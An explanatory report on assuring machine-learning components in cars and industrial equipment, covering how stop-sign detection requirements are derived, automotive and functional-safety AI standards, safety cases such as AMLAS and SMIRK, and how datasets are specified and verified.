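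Hawkins applies the score to stop signs alone, which matters because the mean over all 43 classes of sign in the example's dataset could be high even if the score for stop signs were low. If the other 42 classes scored 0.92 and stop signs scored 0.06, the mean would still be 0.90.

The position requirement, SR3, is lost for a different reason. To count as correct, a detection must overlap the true box by some minimum amount, usually measured as intersection over union, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. This is calculated from pixels, but SR3 is in metres. Suppose the car works out a sign's distance from its apparent size, and a sign 80 metres away appears 20 pixels wide and 20 high. If the network draws a 19-by-19-pixel box inside the true one, the overlap is 361/400, or 0.90, which most tests would count as an excellent match. But the smaller box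 puts the sign 84.2 metres away, an error of 4.2 metres. To stay within 1.2 metres, the network would have to get the width right to about a third of a pixel. A car that measured distance another way, such as with a map or laser scanner, would not have this problem.

Hawkins recognises that developers must justify the choice of threshold against all three safety requirements. For SR3, the example proposes showing that any overlap poor enough to fail the overlap test also violates the distance requirement. For a safety argument, developers instead need to show the converse, that every position error above 1.2 metres makes the detection fail the overlap test, because only then does passing the test rule out such errors. A simpler repair is to measure all three safety requirements directly, at the cut-off the car will use, and keep the composite score for comparing candidate models.

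### Ten chances to see one sign

The decision software does not need to detect the sign in every frame. At 30 mph, a car covers 80 metres in about six seconds and, at 30 frames a second, records about 180 frames. SR1 allows the network to miss the sign in nine of them. If the car needed only one detection in ten frames, a 5% miss rate would seem to make the chance of overlooking the sign 0.05¹⁰, or about one in 10¹³.

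That multiplication is valid only if the misses are independent, meaning that a miss in one frame does not make a miss in the next more likely. Fog, a low sun, graffiti on the sign and a branch in front of it all break this assumption, because each affects all ten frames. The table compares three networks on roads where 5% of the approaches to stop signs are in fog. All three miss 5% of frames on average, so they all meet SR1.

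| Miss rate per frame in clear weather | Miss rate per frame in fog | Average miss rate | Chance of missing all ten frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 5% | About 1 in 10¹³ |
| 1% | 81% | 5% | About 1 in 160 |
| 0% | 100% | 5% | 1 in 20 |

Even the middle figure is optimistic, because it is based on treating the frames within one foggy approach as independent. At that figure, a car that meets 100 stop signs in 1,000 miles would miss about 0.6 of them, compared with five for the last network.

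The safety analysis in the example starts with the right quantity, the chance of missing a sign entirely. But the requirement is then expressed as a percentage of frames, and the same percentage is compatible with almost any chance of missing the sign. Developers could avoid this by keeping a requirement that applies each time a vehicle approaches a sign, and by testing it separately in fog, glare and other difficult conditions.

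MLR2 does part of this job if the score must reach 0.90 at every level of fog, not just on average. Hawkins's verification team added artificial haze to images and increased it until the chosen model failed. The model kept its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. Somebody still has to convert that level into metres of visibility on a real road. Hawkins suggests that, after such a finding, the developers could renegotiate the requirements so that the system operates only up to a certain level of fog. That would narrow the ODD, as EASA also allows, and the car would then need a reliable way to detect when the fog is too thick.

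### From model requirements to data requirements

Hawkins next turns the two model requirements into five data requirements (DRs), which cover relevance (DR1 and DR2), accuracy (DR3), balance (DR4) and completeness (DR5). The developers start with about 52,000 images from German roads, although the car will drive in the UK.

| Data requirement | How the example meets it |
|---|---|
| DR1: images are sufficiently representative of those from the car's own camera | The original camera was a different one, but had comparable performance and the same resolution |
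| DR2: all signs are ones found on UK roads | The team removes images of signs that the UK does not use |
| DR3: each box contains the whole sign, even where something hides part of it | The team trains its labellers and checks random samples of their work |
| DR4: every sign in the UK regulations has an equal number of samples | The team merges rare wildlife warnings into one class and uses fewer of the plentiful speed-limit signs |
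| DR5: the samples represent every viable combination of the conditions in MLR2 | The team adds synthetic images where real ones are too few, as with heavy rain |

DR3 is the easiest to check, since an assessor can open a sample of images and see whether the boxes are right. DR1 has no pass mark, so the assessor must decide what counts as "sufficiently representative". The evidence for DR2 satisfies its wording but may not serve its purpose, because removing German signs does not add the British signs that Germany lacks. Germans also drive on the right, so most signs in the images are on the opposite side of the road from where they would be in Britain.

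The example does not meet DR4 as written. The UK regulations define far more than 43 signs, and merging wildlife warnings into one class balances the classes but leaves the individual signs unbalanced. This hardly matters for stop signs, but a requirement that developers reinterpret when it is inconvenient is weak evidence. It would be better to record the change and explain why it is safe.

DR5 is hard to meet because the six conditions produce well over a thousand combinations. The developers fill the gaps by using a simple mathematical model to create fog and generative AI to create rain and glare, and they check random samples of the AI's output. The verification team also uses altered images where it cannot obtain real ones. If both teams create fog in the same way, a good result may show only that the network copes with that kind of artificial fog.

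Meeting all five requirements would not guarantee a score of 0.90. In the V-model, an engineer can often argue from a design that the requirement above it will hold. Here, the data requirements only make a good model more likely, so the team has to train one and test it. Hawkins's developers train many candidates, starting from the weights of an earlier truck system, and choose one that balances missed signs against false detections. People not involved in development create the verification data.

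### Where the vehicle numbers come from

Hawkins gives neither the acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles nor the calculation that derives 95% from it. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) identifies this step as a general weakness. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that someone has already divided the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. At Level 3, where the car drives itself but a person must take over when prompted, the earlier standards do not provide that division.

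A new international project, led jointly by Chinese and American experts, aims to supply such numbers. In *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026), a Chinese state-media article, Li Bo of China's automotive standards institute gives a limit for automated driving of one failure per 10,000 operating hours. Engineers would then divide this limit among the AI subsystems in different scenarios. A car averaging 30 mph would travel 300,000 miles in that time and, at 100 stop signs per 1,000 miles, pass 30,000 signs. Even if every allowed failure were a missed stop sign, the car could miss only one in 30,000, whereas the middle network in the fog table misses one in 160.

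*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) examines the use of language models in cars, including the hazard that a slow model delays a steering action. It finds that the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 are incomplete for such models, and notes that ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on value alignment.

ISO is replacing ISO/PAS 8800 with a full standard in several parts. It marked the specification for revision in February 2026. On 7 October it registered two projects, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026), for definitions and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026), for general requirements that apply to any AI technology. Later parts can add detail for particular methods, such as machine learning. Work on an international report of worked examples began in June, according to *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* (2026),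 a project entry from DIN, the German standards body.

### Industrial equipment

For other industries, the nearest equivalent is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in 2024. The Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted its text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report notes that mature functional safety standards do not deal with AI, and that some forbid it.

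It covers three ways in which AI can relate to a safety function, meaning a function that keeps equipment in a safe state or brings it to one. AI can carry out the safety function itself. A conventional safety function can protect people from a machine that AI controls. Or engineers can use AI as a tool when they design a safety function. The report then grades the uses of AI more finely, into usage levels. The examples in this table imagine a factory with a metal press:

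| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety system, where it can make automated decisions | A network stops the press when it detects a hand |
| A2 | Works inside the safety system, but without automated decisions | A network checks the safety sensors for wear |
| B1 | Helps only in development, for a function that can make automated decisions | A tool generates the press's stopping logic |
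| B2 | Helps only in development, without automated decisions | A tool suggests test cases |
| C | Works outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A scheduler changes how often workers reach into the press |
| D | Cannot affect the safety function, because engineers have separated the two | A camera on its own computer inspects finished parts |

A second scale sorts AI technology into three classes. Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review with existing safety standards. In Class II, existing standards provide only part of the assurance, but additional methods can supply the rest. In Class III, no known methods reduce the risk enough. One product can contain several classes. In the report's example, a neural network runs on ordinary C++ libraries, which belong in Class I, while the deep learning model itself is more likely to fall into Class II or III.

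Engineers consider the usage level and the technology class together. At usage level D, any class is acceptable, and the AI may keep learning in operation. At all other levels, learning must stop before the system enters service, and the report describes no way to make Class III technology acceptable. Class II technology needs "an appropriate set of requirements", which engineers derive from existing safety concepts and the methods the report surveys.

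This scheme helps engineers see where AI creates a risk, but it does not settle the hardest cases. The network that detects a hand in the press belongs in Class II if adequate methods exist to assure its safety, and in Class III if they don't, so engineers can't classify it until they know whether they can make it safe enough. They might agree easily on a small network with two inputs but disagree about one that interprets camera images.

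Factories can often avoid the question by using conventional technology for the safety function. If a light curtain, a row of light beams across the opening, stops the press whenever something interrupts a beam, the AI that runs the press does not need to recognise hands. This works because a simple sensor can detect the danger and stopping is safe. The stop-sign detector has no simple substitute. A map could show permanent signs, but not a temporary one that workers put up yesterday.

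ISO/PAS 8800 adapts parts of TR 5469 to cars but does not use TR 5469's classes and levels. Its guidance corresponds to TR 5469's levels A1, A2 and C, and it gives no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI.

### The successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440

TR 5469 is informative, so it places no requirements on manufacturers. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification with requirements in Part 1, guidance in Part 2 and examples in Part 3. The series covers the same three relations between AI and safety functions. DIN describes Part 1 as a document for use with existing functional safety standards, so it would supplement IEC 61508. According to BSI, a joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing the series. Part 3 also considers how security threats can affect an AI system's safety, a subject that the first issue of the aviation standard leaves out.

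The work started as a single document, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Requirements* (2024). In May 2024 that project ended, and ISO and IEC registered Part 1 as a new one. Voting and comments on a committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, the latest step recorded in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* (2026). Until ISO and IEC publish Part 1, a manufacturer that wants a neural network to stop a press can use TR 5469 to organise its reasoning, but the series gives an assessor no AI-specific requirements to check.

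## What does a safety case add to following a process?

A process standard lists the work developers must do but seldom explains why that work is enough. Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, observe that people often argue implicitly that software is fit for safety-critical use because it conforms to a standard. This argument is easy to accept for an airliner's conventional code because aviation software has a good safety record. Learned components have no comparable record, and there is no agreed list of activities that experience has shown to be enough. Many researchers therefore want developers to write a safety case for each system, setting out the argument so that an assessor can examine it.

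### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case starts from a claim, such as "the car brakes in time for pedestrians in fog". The evidence might be a test in which the car's neural network found 98% of the pedestrians in 10,000 foggy images. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Here it holds only if the test images resemble the fog the car will meet, the labels are right, and finding 98% of pedestrians is enough to brake in time. Each of these conditions is a further claim that needs its own support, and engineers keep dividing claims until they can point directly to evidence. They often draw the result as a tree in a format called Goal Structuring Notation.

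*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces these notations to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who called the reason that links evidence to a claim a "warrant". Most safety arguments are inductive, so even good evidence makes the claim probable, not certain.

A safety case adds a warrant, an explanation of why the evidence supports the safety claim. Developers following a process could record 100% structural coverage of a neural network as a completed step, but they would find it much harder to explain why that figure rules out unintended behaviour.

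### AMLAS, stage by stage

The University of York's method, AMLAS, gives developers a template for arguing that a learned component is safe. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages. These resemble the steps of the W-shaped process, but each ends with a written argument. The method is mainly for supervised learning that finishes before the system enters service.

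In the scoping stage, engineers decide which of the system's safety requirements depend on the ML component. In one of the guide's examples, a self-driving car must identify pedestrians at a crossing from 50 metres away. If another sensor helps identify them, the component's requirement can be less demanding. The stage produces the component's requirement and an argument that links it to the system and its surroundings. The argument assumes that the system-level requirements are correct, which the safety case for the whole vehicle has to justify.

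**Requirements.** The engineers translate "identify pedestrians" into requirements they can test on a network, such as an accuracy of at least 0.93 and a position error of no more than five pixels. They must also require robustness, such as finding people whatever their pose. As evidence that the translation is right, experts review it, or engineers simulate a system that exactly meets the requirements and check whether it behaves safely. Such a simulation could expose the weakness of the per-frame requirement in the stop-sign example, provided the simulated misses cluster as real ones do.

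Developers write and justify data requirements, and log how they collected and processed the data. They produce development data for training and validation, and internal test data for comparing candidate models. Other people gather a third set, the verification data, to find inputs on which the model fails. They keep this set from the developers, who can then reuse the internal test data without compromising the final check.

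**Learning.** A development log records why the team chose a type of model, its settings and its trade-offs. If five candidates all exceed the minimum accuracy for every class of object, but each is best at a different class, the log shows an assessor why the team chose one over the others. The internal test results are the rest of the evidence.

During verification, people sufficiently independent of the developers check every ML safety requirement by testing, mathematical proof or both. They document the results and how they kept the verification data away from the developers.

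**Deployment.** Engineers install the model in the system and run it through realistic scenarios. They also list the errors they expect and show that the system can tolerate them. In the guide's example, a network that falls short of 80% accuracy in some frames is acceptable because the car acts on the majority result from several consecutive frames. As with the stop sign, the argument needs evidence that the errors don't cluster.

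Verification results are direct evidence of whether the model finds pedestrians. Records of data and training give reasons to trust the model and its tests, but cannot show that it finds anyone. Hawkins calls reasoning from the first kind of evidence a risk argument and reasoning from the second a confidence argument, and recommends keeping them apart because a case that mixes them tends to become so long that readers lose sight of the hazards.

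AMLAS leaves developers to work out some difficult claims, including that the test environment is sufficiently like the real one. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) criticises the method for concentrating on development, not fully covering systems that learn in service, and lacking tools to manage evidence. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) extends AMLAS to reinforcement learning, under the name AMLAS-RL.

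### What UL 4600 does differently

UL 4600 is an American standard for vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. Its third edition, published in March 2023, added self-driving trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). UL 4600 lists the topics that a safety case for the whole product must address, and the company builds its own argument, whereas AMLAS provides a ready-made argument for one component. Philip Koopman, who led the drafting of UL 4600, says in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* that companies have no flexibility in how they describe the vehicle's safety and must follow the standard's rules if they want others to believe the explanation.

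The lists include hazards that the writers of a safety case might never think of. For example, the standard covers physical damage to sensors, so an assessor can see the gap if a company ignores it. But answering every item does not prove that a system is safe. The scope statement in UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* describes the requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient, and says design teams are expected to add their own items.

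### SMIRK, a complete published case

The fullest published application of AMLAS is for SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that runs only in a simulator. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) worked through all six stages and released the software, the data and the whole safety case, with its 34 items of evidence and supporting material. They believe this was the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by anyone other than its creators.

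SMIRK combines a radar with a camera. When the radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network checks the latest camera image for a pedestrian. If it detects one, a "safety cage" runs two more checks before the car brakes. A second network, the anomaly detector, checks whether the object resembles the training data, and a set of rules tests whether the result is physically plausible. The team added the cage because its hazard analysis showed that a driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system misses, but can do nothing when the car brakes hard for a traffic cone.

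The team kept the ODD very small: a rural single-lane road on a clear day, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. It generated 4,928 simulated scenarios with pedestrians and 100 with simple shapes such as cones and cubes. The simulator offered eight human figures, and the team put different ones in each dataset. The development data contained two men and a woman in casual or business clothes. The verification data contained a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker. Engineers who had taken no part in developing the model ran the verification, on 208,884 images:

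| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | At most 1% in the specification, 3% in the results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

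The network alone produced too many false detections. Within 80 metres, the safety cage cut them from 330 to 23 but raised missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. Borg and colleagues conclude that the system meets all its requirements, but their figures give two reasons to doubt this.

One concerns the last row of the table. The specification requires that in 99% of five-frame sequences the network misses a pedestrian no more than once, so at most 1% may fail. The results, however, use a limit of 3%. The measured failure rate of 2.3% is within that limit but exceeds the specified 1%.

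The other doubt is that the safety cage makes the system miss one kind of pedestrian far more often. The cage added 2,762 misses, all within 50 metres of the car, and 2,546 of them were images of the construction worker, raising the misses of that figure from 54 to 2,600. The anomaly detector most likely took the worker for an unfamiliar object, because the training data contained no one dressed that way, although the ODD includes road workers. The overall miss rate still easily met its requirement. The cage also keeps rejecting any object it has rejected once, so a single mistake could stop the car from braking for that person at all.

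Tests of the complete system did not reveal this problem. The team ran 25 scenarios with pedestrians, chosen to cover every pair of conditions, and the car began to brake immediately in all of them, including four with the construction worker. It avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, it hit a person at almost its full speed of 16 metres per second because the person had started only 20 metres away and run towards it. Both collisions count as passes because the top-level requirement is only that the car starts braking. The car never braked for the simple shapes.

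Borg and colleagues state that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle. The simulated scenes hardly vary and contain only what someone adds to them, so the network was exposed to very few kinds of non-pedestrian object. Every pedestrian also had the same radar signature. The industrial partners were so wary of liability that the team removed most of the record of who had contributed what. An operator relying on a real safety case would need to know who takes responsibility for it.

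Even so, the case's explicit argument lets an assessor find the two limits and the construction worker, which a statement that the team had completed all six stages would not have revealed. The requirements and results are public, so a reader can compare them.

More recent work applies the approach to other driving systems. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) lists safety cases for the component of Baidu's Apollo software that predicts other road users' movements and for reinforcement learning in small research vehicles made by Quanser. It also develops its own argument patterns for SimLingo, a driving model that combines vision, language and control of the car.

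### The confirmation-bias objection

The safety researcher Nancy Leveson has made the best-known argument against safety cases, notably in Leveson (2011), *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*. Hawkins summarises the main objection as confirmation bias: people who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is and tend to overlook evidence that it isn't. The pressure to do this grows if they write the case after the design is finished, when a bad finding would be expensive and the case can no longer improve the product.

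Critics of safety cases often cite the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that had one. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance* quotes the official review's findings that the safety case took nearly four years, cost more than £400,000 and missed the key dangers. The people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

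The review, led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that a properly prepared safety case would have prevented the loss, Hawkins reports. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* lists the proposed reforms, which include making the documents shorter, writing them in-house and renaming them "Risk Cases". The new name was meant to remind writers that their job is to manage risk, not to assume safety.

Independent review, the most obvious remedy, is not always enough. The Nimrod case had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. SMIRK had separate verification engineers and formal inspections of its specifications, and its developers still counted 2.3% as a pass. A reviewer who arrives late also has to work with the questions the developers chose to answer.

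Hawkins therefore wants developers to challenge their own argument each time they divide a claim, before the independent review. They look for rebuttals, which are reasons to think a claim is false, and undercutting challenges, which are reasons to think the evidence does not support it. In the worked example, the case for an insulin pump covers three hazards: low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. Experience with earlier pumps shows that some patients are allergic to the materials, so the developers add that hazard, justify how they searched for others, and set up a system for users to report new ones. They keep a record of each challenge and the response, even after resolving it. For SMIRK, the same exercise might have led someone to ask whether the anomaly detector would reject people in unfamiliar clothes.

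Developers can also fill a safety case with weak objections that are easy to answer. *Defeater Cards* (2026), named after the technical term for an objection, warns that this can inflate confidence. It proposes a standard record of each objection that includes the reasoning behind it, the assumptions it depends on and how serious it would be if true. The reasoning matters most when developers dismiss an objection, because a reviewer can use it to check that decision.

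Some researchers try to measure confidence in the argument, but *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that how to calculate it is still a research topic, and that in practice it is often a matter of judgement. To see why, suppose a case needs ten claims to be true, and the assessors are 95% confident in each. Their confidence in the whole case should be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, if the doubts are independent, but 95% if all ten doubts come from one possible mistake, such as unrepresentative data. The developers could also raise the 60% figure to 77% without any new evidence, by merging the ten claims into five and keeping 95% for each.

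None of these remedies removes the bias completely. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research showing that a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce. Recorded challenges at least give a sceptical outsider something to check.

### Do safety cases make systems safer?

Nobody has shown conclusively that safety cases make systems safer. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) gives two reasons, citing the researchers Mark Sujan and Ibrahim Habli. Companies mostly write safety cases in industries where accidents are severe but rare, so there are few accidents to count. Companies also write them in very different ways, which makes it hard to treat "having a safety case" as one intervention.

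When major accidents are rare, it can take decades to tell whether a new rule has prevented any. Suppose an industry averages one major accident every ten years, and accidents happen at random. Even if the rule changes nothing, there is a 37% chance that the next decade will have none. The chance of having none falls to 5% only over about 30 years, and by then the technology and the other rules would have changed too.

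Comparisons between industries are also hard to interpret. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* highlights Leveson's statement that some industries that adopted safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. But offshore drilling would be dangerous under any form of regulation, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of safety cases.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern, but point out that one could ask whether any safety activity works and is worth the cost, and that for most of them nobody has an answer. These include the process standards that a safety case would supplement or replace. Graydon and Holloway write that little is known about whether standards for safety-critical software work, or even what "working" would mean.

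## How can a dataset be specified and verified?

SMIRK, the simulated braking system, probably rejected the construction worker because nobody in its training data was dressed that way. Those missing pictures are the equivalent of a missing requirement in ordinary software, because a learned component's dataset largely serves as its low-level specification. Hawkins describes the data requirements in the stop-sign example as an "encoding" of the requirements on the network. Nobody can write down what a stop sign looks like in fog, so the developers ask for pictures of stop signs in fog.

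The labels are also part of the specification, because they define the right answer for each picture. Suppose the safety engineers want each box to enclose the whole sign, but the labellers box only the part they can see. If the car judges distance by the height of the box, a sign 40 metres away with its lower half behind a parked van will seem to be 80 metres away. A network that learns this rule perfectly will still pass its tests if the labellers followed the same rule in the test set. Reviewers therefore have to check both that the data meet the requirements and that the requirements lead to safe behaviour.

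EASA's 2024 concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, which sets out the W-shaped process, lists properties that data quality requirements should cover. These include accuracy, completeness, representativeness, independence, the origin of the data and protection against corruption. The last two need separate methods. Hawkins also includes balance among the properties to be covered.

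### Accuracy

Data are accurate when the recorded values and labels match the world closely enough for their purpose. EASA traces errors to faulty sources, sensors, sampling, data cleaning and human labellers. A simple range check will catch some errors, such as an air temperature of 500 degrees, but it will miss a wrong value that falls inside the permitted range, which EASA calls an "inlier". For example, if someone enters 41 degrees Fahrenheit in a column meant for Celsius, a cold day is recorded as a very hot one.

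The usual way to check labels is to have a second person review a random sample. If the reviewer checks 300 labels and finds no mistakes, the error rate is probably below 1%, because at 1% there would be only a 5% chance of finding none. But a dataset can meet that limit and still have many errors in an important group of images. If 2% of the images show half-hidden signs and the labellers got a third of those wrong, these mistakes add only 0.67 percentage points to the overall error rate. Hawkins's team trains its labellers specifically on partly hidden signs, and it would make sense to sample those images separately too.

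In 2021 Curtis Northcutt and colleagues found mislabelled examples in the test sets of popular benchmarks, and showed that correcting them could change which model scored best. Wrong labels also limit what a safety test can prove. If 1% of the test labels are wrong, a perfect classifier will appear to fail 1% of the time. To show an error rate of one in 10,000, developers would have to re-examine every disagreement between the model and the labels, and they would still miss the cases where the model repeats a labeller's mistake.

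Car companies increasingly use models to label their data because labeling millions of frames by hand is expensive. In *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, a paper from the chip maker Qualcomm, Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025) note that these models make unpredictable errors, which slows human review. Their pipeline uses general-purpose vision models to look for faulty labels. These models can find mistakes in far more data than a human team could review, but they may fail on the same cases as the model that produced the labels.

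### Completeness

A dataset is complete when it covers all the conditions in which the component has to work. One test EASA suggests is to divide the operational design domain (ODD) into cells and count the data points in each. The stop-sign example has six features. Rain, fog and glare angle have four levels each, and ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign have three each, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. Hawkins wants the features covered for every class of sign, so with 43 classes there are 74,304 cells.

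The original collection has about 52,000 images, so at least 22,000 cells must be empty even if every image falls in a different cell. If the images were scattered at random, about half the cells would be empty. The real share is probably higher, because most driving takes place in ordinary weather. The team later removed irrelevant signs and merged rare classes, which reduces both numbers.

The size of the gap depends heavily on how the developers count:

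| What the data must cover | Stop signs only | All 43 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Every combination of the six features | 1,728 | 74,304 |
| The same, without glare in heavy rain or dense fog | 1,161 | 49,923 |
| Every combination, with each feature split twice as finely | 110,592 | 4,755,456 |
| Every pair of feature levels | 183 | 7,869 |

The second row matters because Hawkins requires only "viable" combinations. Suppose the experts decide that heavy rain and dense fog always hide the sun, and rule out glare in both. There are then fewer cells than images, and the dataset looks much closer to complete. But a low sun can shine under a rain cloud onto a wet road, which is one of the hardest conditions for a camera. An expert who wrongly calls a combination impossible removes it from both the training data and the tests.

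Pair coverage is much easier to achieve. Each image covers 15 pairs, so 52,000 images could plausibly cover all 7,869. But they could still lack combinations of three conditions, such as partly hidden signs in fog and low light. Hawkins's verification team added that combination after asking experts what causes problems for human drivers or earlier automated vehicles.

One image in a cell is also poor evidence that the network works there. To show with 95% confidence that the network finds at least 95% of stop signs in a given cell, testers need 59 independent images with no misses. Doing this for all 1,728 cells would take about 102,000 images for stop signs alone.

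Developers can fill empty cells with synthetic images, but this makes it easy to inflate the number of filled cells. Software could fill all 74,304 cells by adding every combination of rain, fog, glare, darkness, obstruction and damage to 43 photographs, one for each class. The dataset would still show only 43 real scenes. Assessors should therefore check how many different signs and places the images in each cell come from. EASA says test sets should ideally consist of real data, with synthetic data added where appropriate, for example at the edge of an aircraft's flight envelope. It makes an exception for models that imitate an existing high-fidelity simulation, for which all the data may come from that simulation.

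Counting cells cannot reveal a feature that nobody listed. For example, a stop sign held by a road worker can appear undamaged and unobstructed, in clear weather and normal light, and so fall in a cell that already contains thousands of images. EASA calls such an input a "novelty" because it lies inside the ODD as written but would lie outside if the engineers had described the conditions properly. Finding novelties takes expert review and operational experience.

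### Representativeness and balance

EASA calls a dataset representative when its key characteristics are distributed much as they are in the intended application. A dataset may include foggy images, as completeness requires, but still be unrepresentative if their proportion is wrong. Standard statistical tests can check representativeness for simple parameters, such as altitude, time of day or image brightness.

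Suppose weather records show that 5% of driving takes place in fog, and a sample of 1,000 images contains 20 foggy ones instead of the expected 50. The chi-square test squares the difference between the actual and expected numbers in each category, divides by the expected number and adds the results. Here the total is 30²/50 + 30²/950, or about 18.9. A representative random sample would exceed 3.84 only one time in twenty, so this dataset fails the test.

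The dataset would pass with 50 foggy images, even if all 50 came from the same motorway on the same morning. EASA warns that such tests may be too shallow for images, because nobody can specify every possible background. The German images in the stop-sign example could match British roads in brightness, rainfall and time of day, yet show most signs on the wrong side of the road for Britain.

Other methods work on the images themselves. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the data vary most and plots each image along two or three of them. Clusters and gaps in the plot may point to missing data, but an analyst still has to decide whether a gap is a flaw in the dataset or a real feature of the world. A second method trains a discriminator, a function that estimates how likely a dataset is to come from the intended conditions. Developers can check without labels that it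 gives high values for suitable datasets and low values for unsuitable ones, but they need trustworthy examples of both. A third method compares the training set with the test set. Two samples from the same German roads will match well even if British roads look different, so a match doesn't show that the data are suitable for British roads.

Developers could try several of the many available methods and report the one that gives the best result. EASA therefore asks them to decide in advance what the method must achieve, which guards against the confirmation bias that critics find in safety cases.

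Balance means having similar numbers of examples in each class, and developers can test it by counting. It helps in training because a network can otherwise ignore a very rare class with little increase in its overall error. But it conflicts with representativeness, since real roads have far more speed-limit signs than stop signs. Hawkins therefore wants the development data to be balanced but does not apply this requirement in the same way to the verification data.

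The mix of conditions in a test set can change the score dramatically. The network from the earlier fog table misses 1% of frames in clear weather and 81% in fog. If 1% of the test images are foggy, it misses 1.8% of all frames. At 5% it misses 5%, and in a test set split equally between fog and clear weather it misses 41%. Each figure is correct for its test set, but at most one can match the roads where the car will drive. If someone knows how often each condition occurs on those roads, a sensible solution is to collect extra foggy images, measure each condition separately, and weight the results by those frequencies.

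### Independence

The test set can estimate performance on new inputs only if its own inputs are new. EASA defines two datasets as independent when they share no data and have a certain level of statistical independence, although it suggests that developers could accept some shared data for low-criticality uses.

Failures of independence are the main form of accidental data contamination. Researchers call them leakage because they give the model information in training that it would not have in service. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan documented in 2023 that leakage had produced over-optimistic results in many scientific fields that use machine learning. A single column in a table can cause it. If a model predicts which aircraft have corrosion, and its training records include a repair code that mechanics enter after finding corrosion, it will score very well in testing but be useless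 before an inspection, when the code has not yet been entered.

With images, leakage usually comes from how developers split the data. In the stop-sign example, they set aside 20% of the images in each class for internal testing. Suppose a camera recorded each physical sign in 30 successive frames. If the developers choose the 20% frame by frame, the chance that all 30 frames of a sign stay in the development data is 0.8³⁰, or about one in 800. Almost every sign would appear in both sets, and the network could score well by memorizing individual signs and their surroundings. A search for exact duplicates would miss this leakage because no image would appear twice. Splitting by physical sign, or better by road, avoids the problem.

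Abbaspour and colleagues describe two ways researchers have looked for leakage in driving data. One uses a perceptual hash, a short fingerprint that stays nearly the same when an image changes slightly, to find near-duplicates in the training and test sets. Its developers tried it on two driving datasets, Cirrus and KITTI. The other compares locations. In the widely used nuScenes and Argoverse 2 datasets, the same places often appear in the training, validation and test sets. When researchers separated the sets geographically, models that draw road maps from sensor data performed significantly worse, and some earlier conclusions about which designs worked best came into doubt.

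Even geographic separation may not be enough to make test data independent. Abbaspour and colleagues also count it as a violation of independence if all the data come from the same streets, weather and traffic. Testing a network on new German roads can show that it handles German roads, but it gives little evidence of how the network would perform in Britain. Testing in a new country checks representativeness as well as independence, so a poor score there could reflect a problem with either.

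### What the MLEAP project found

MLEAP, a research project that EASA managed, is the largest attempt to turn completeness and representativeness into practical tests. Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues draw on more than 80 references in the project's executive summary, *MLEAP*, to identify more than fifteen factors that influence the two properties, including the complexity of the task, the type of model and the required performance. The team tried the most promising methods on small datasets, then on larger ones, and finally on three aviation cases: a speech-to-text system for air traffic control, a camera system that looks for damage on aircraft, and a collision-avoidance system for drones.

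No method directly measured either property, and none could isolate the effect of even a few of the factors. All of them needed careful expert analysis, and no single tool was enough for any problem. The methods gave usable results on tables of numbers and on images, but the speech experiments did not help. The team still found the results encouraging because it dismissed few methods and several helped to structure an assessment.

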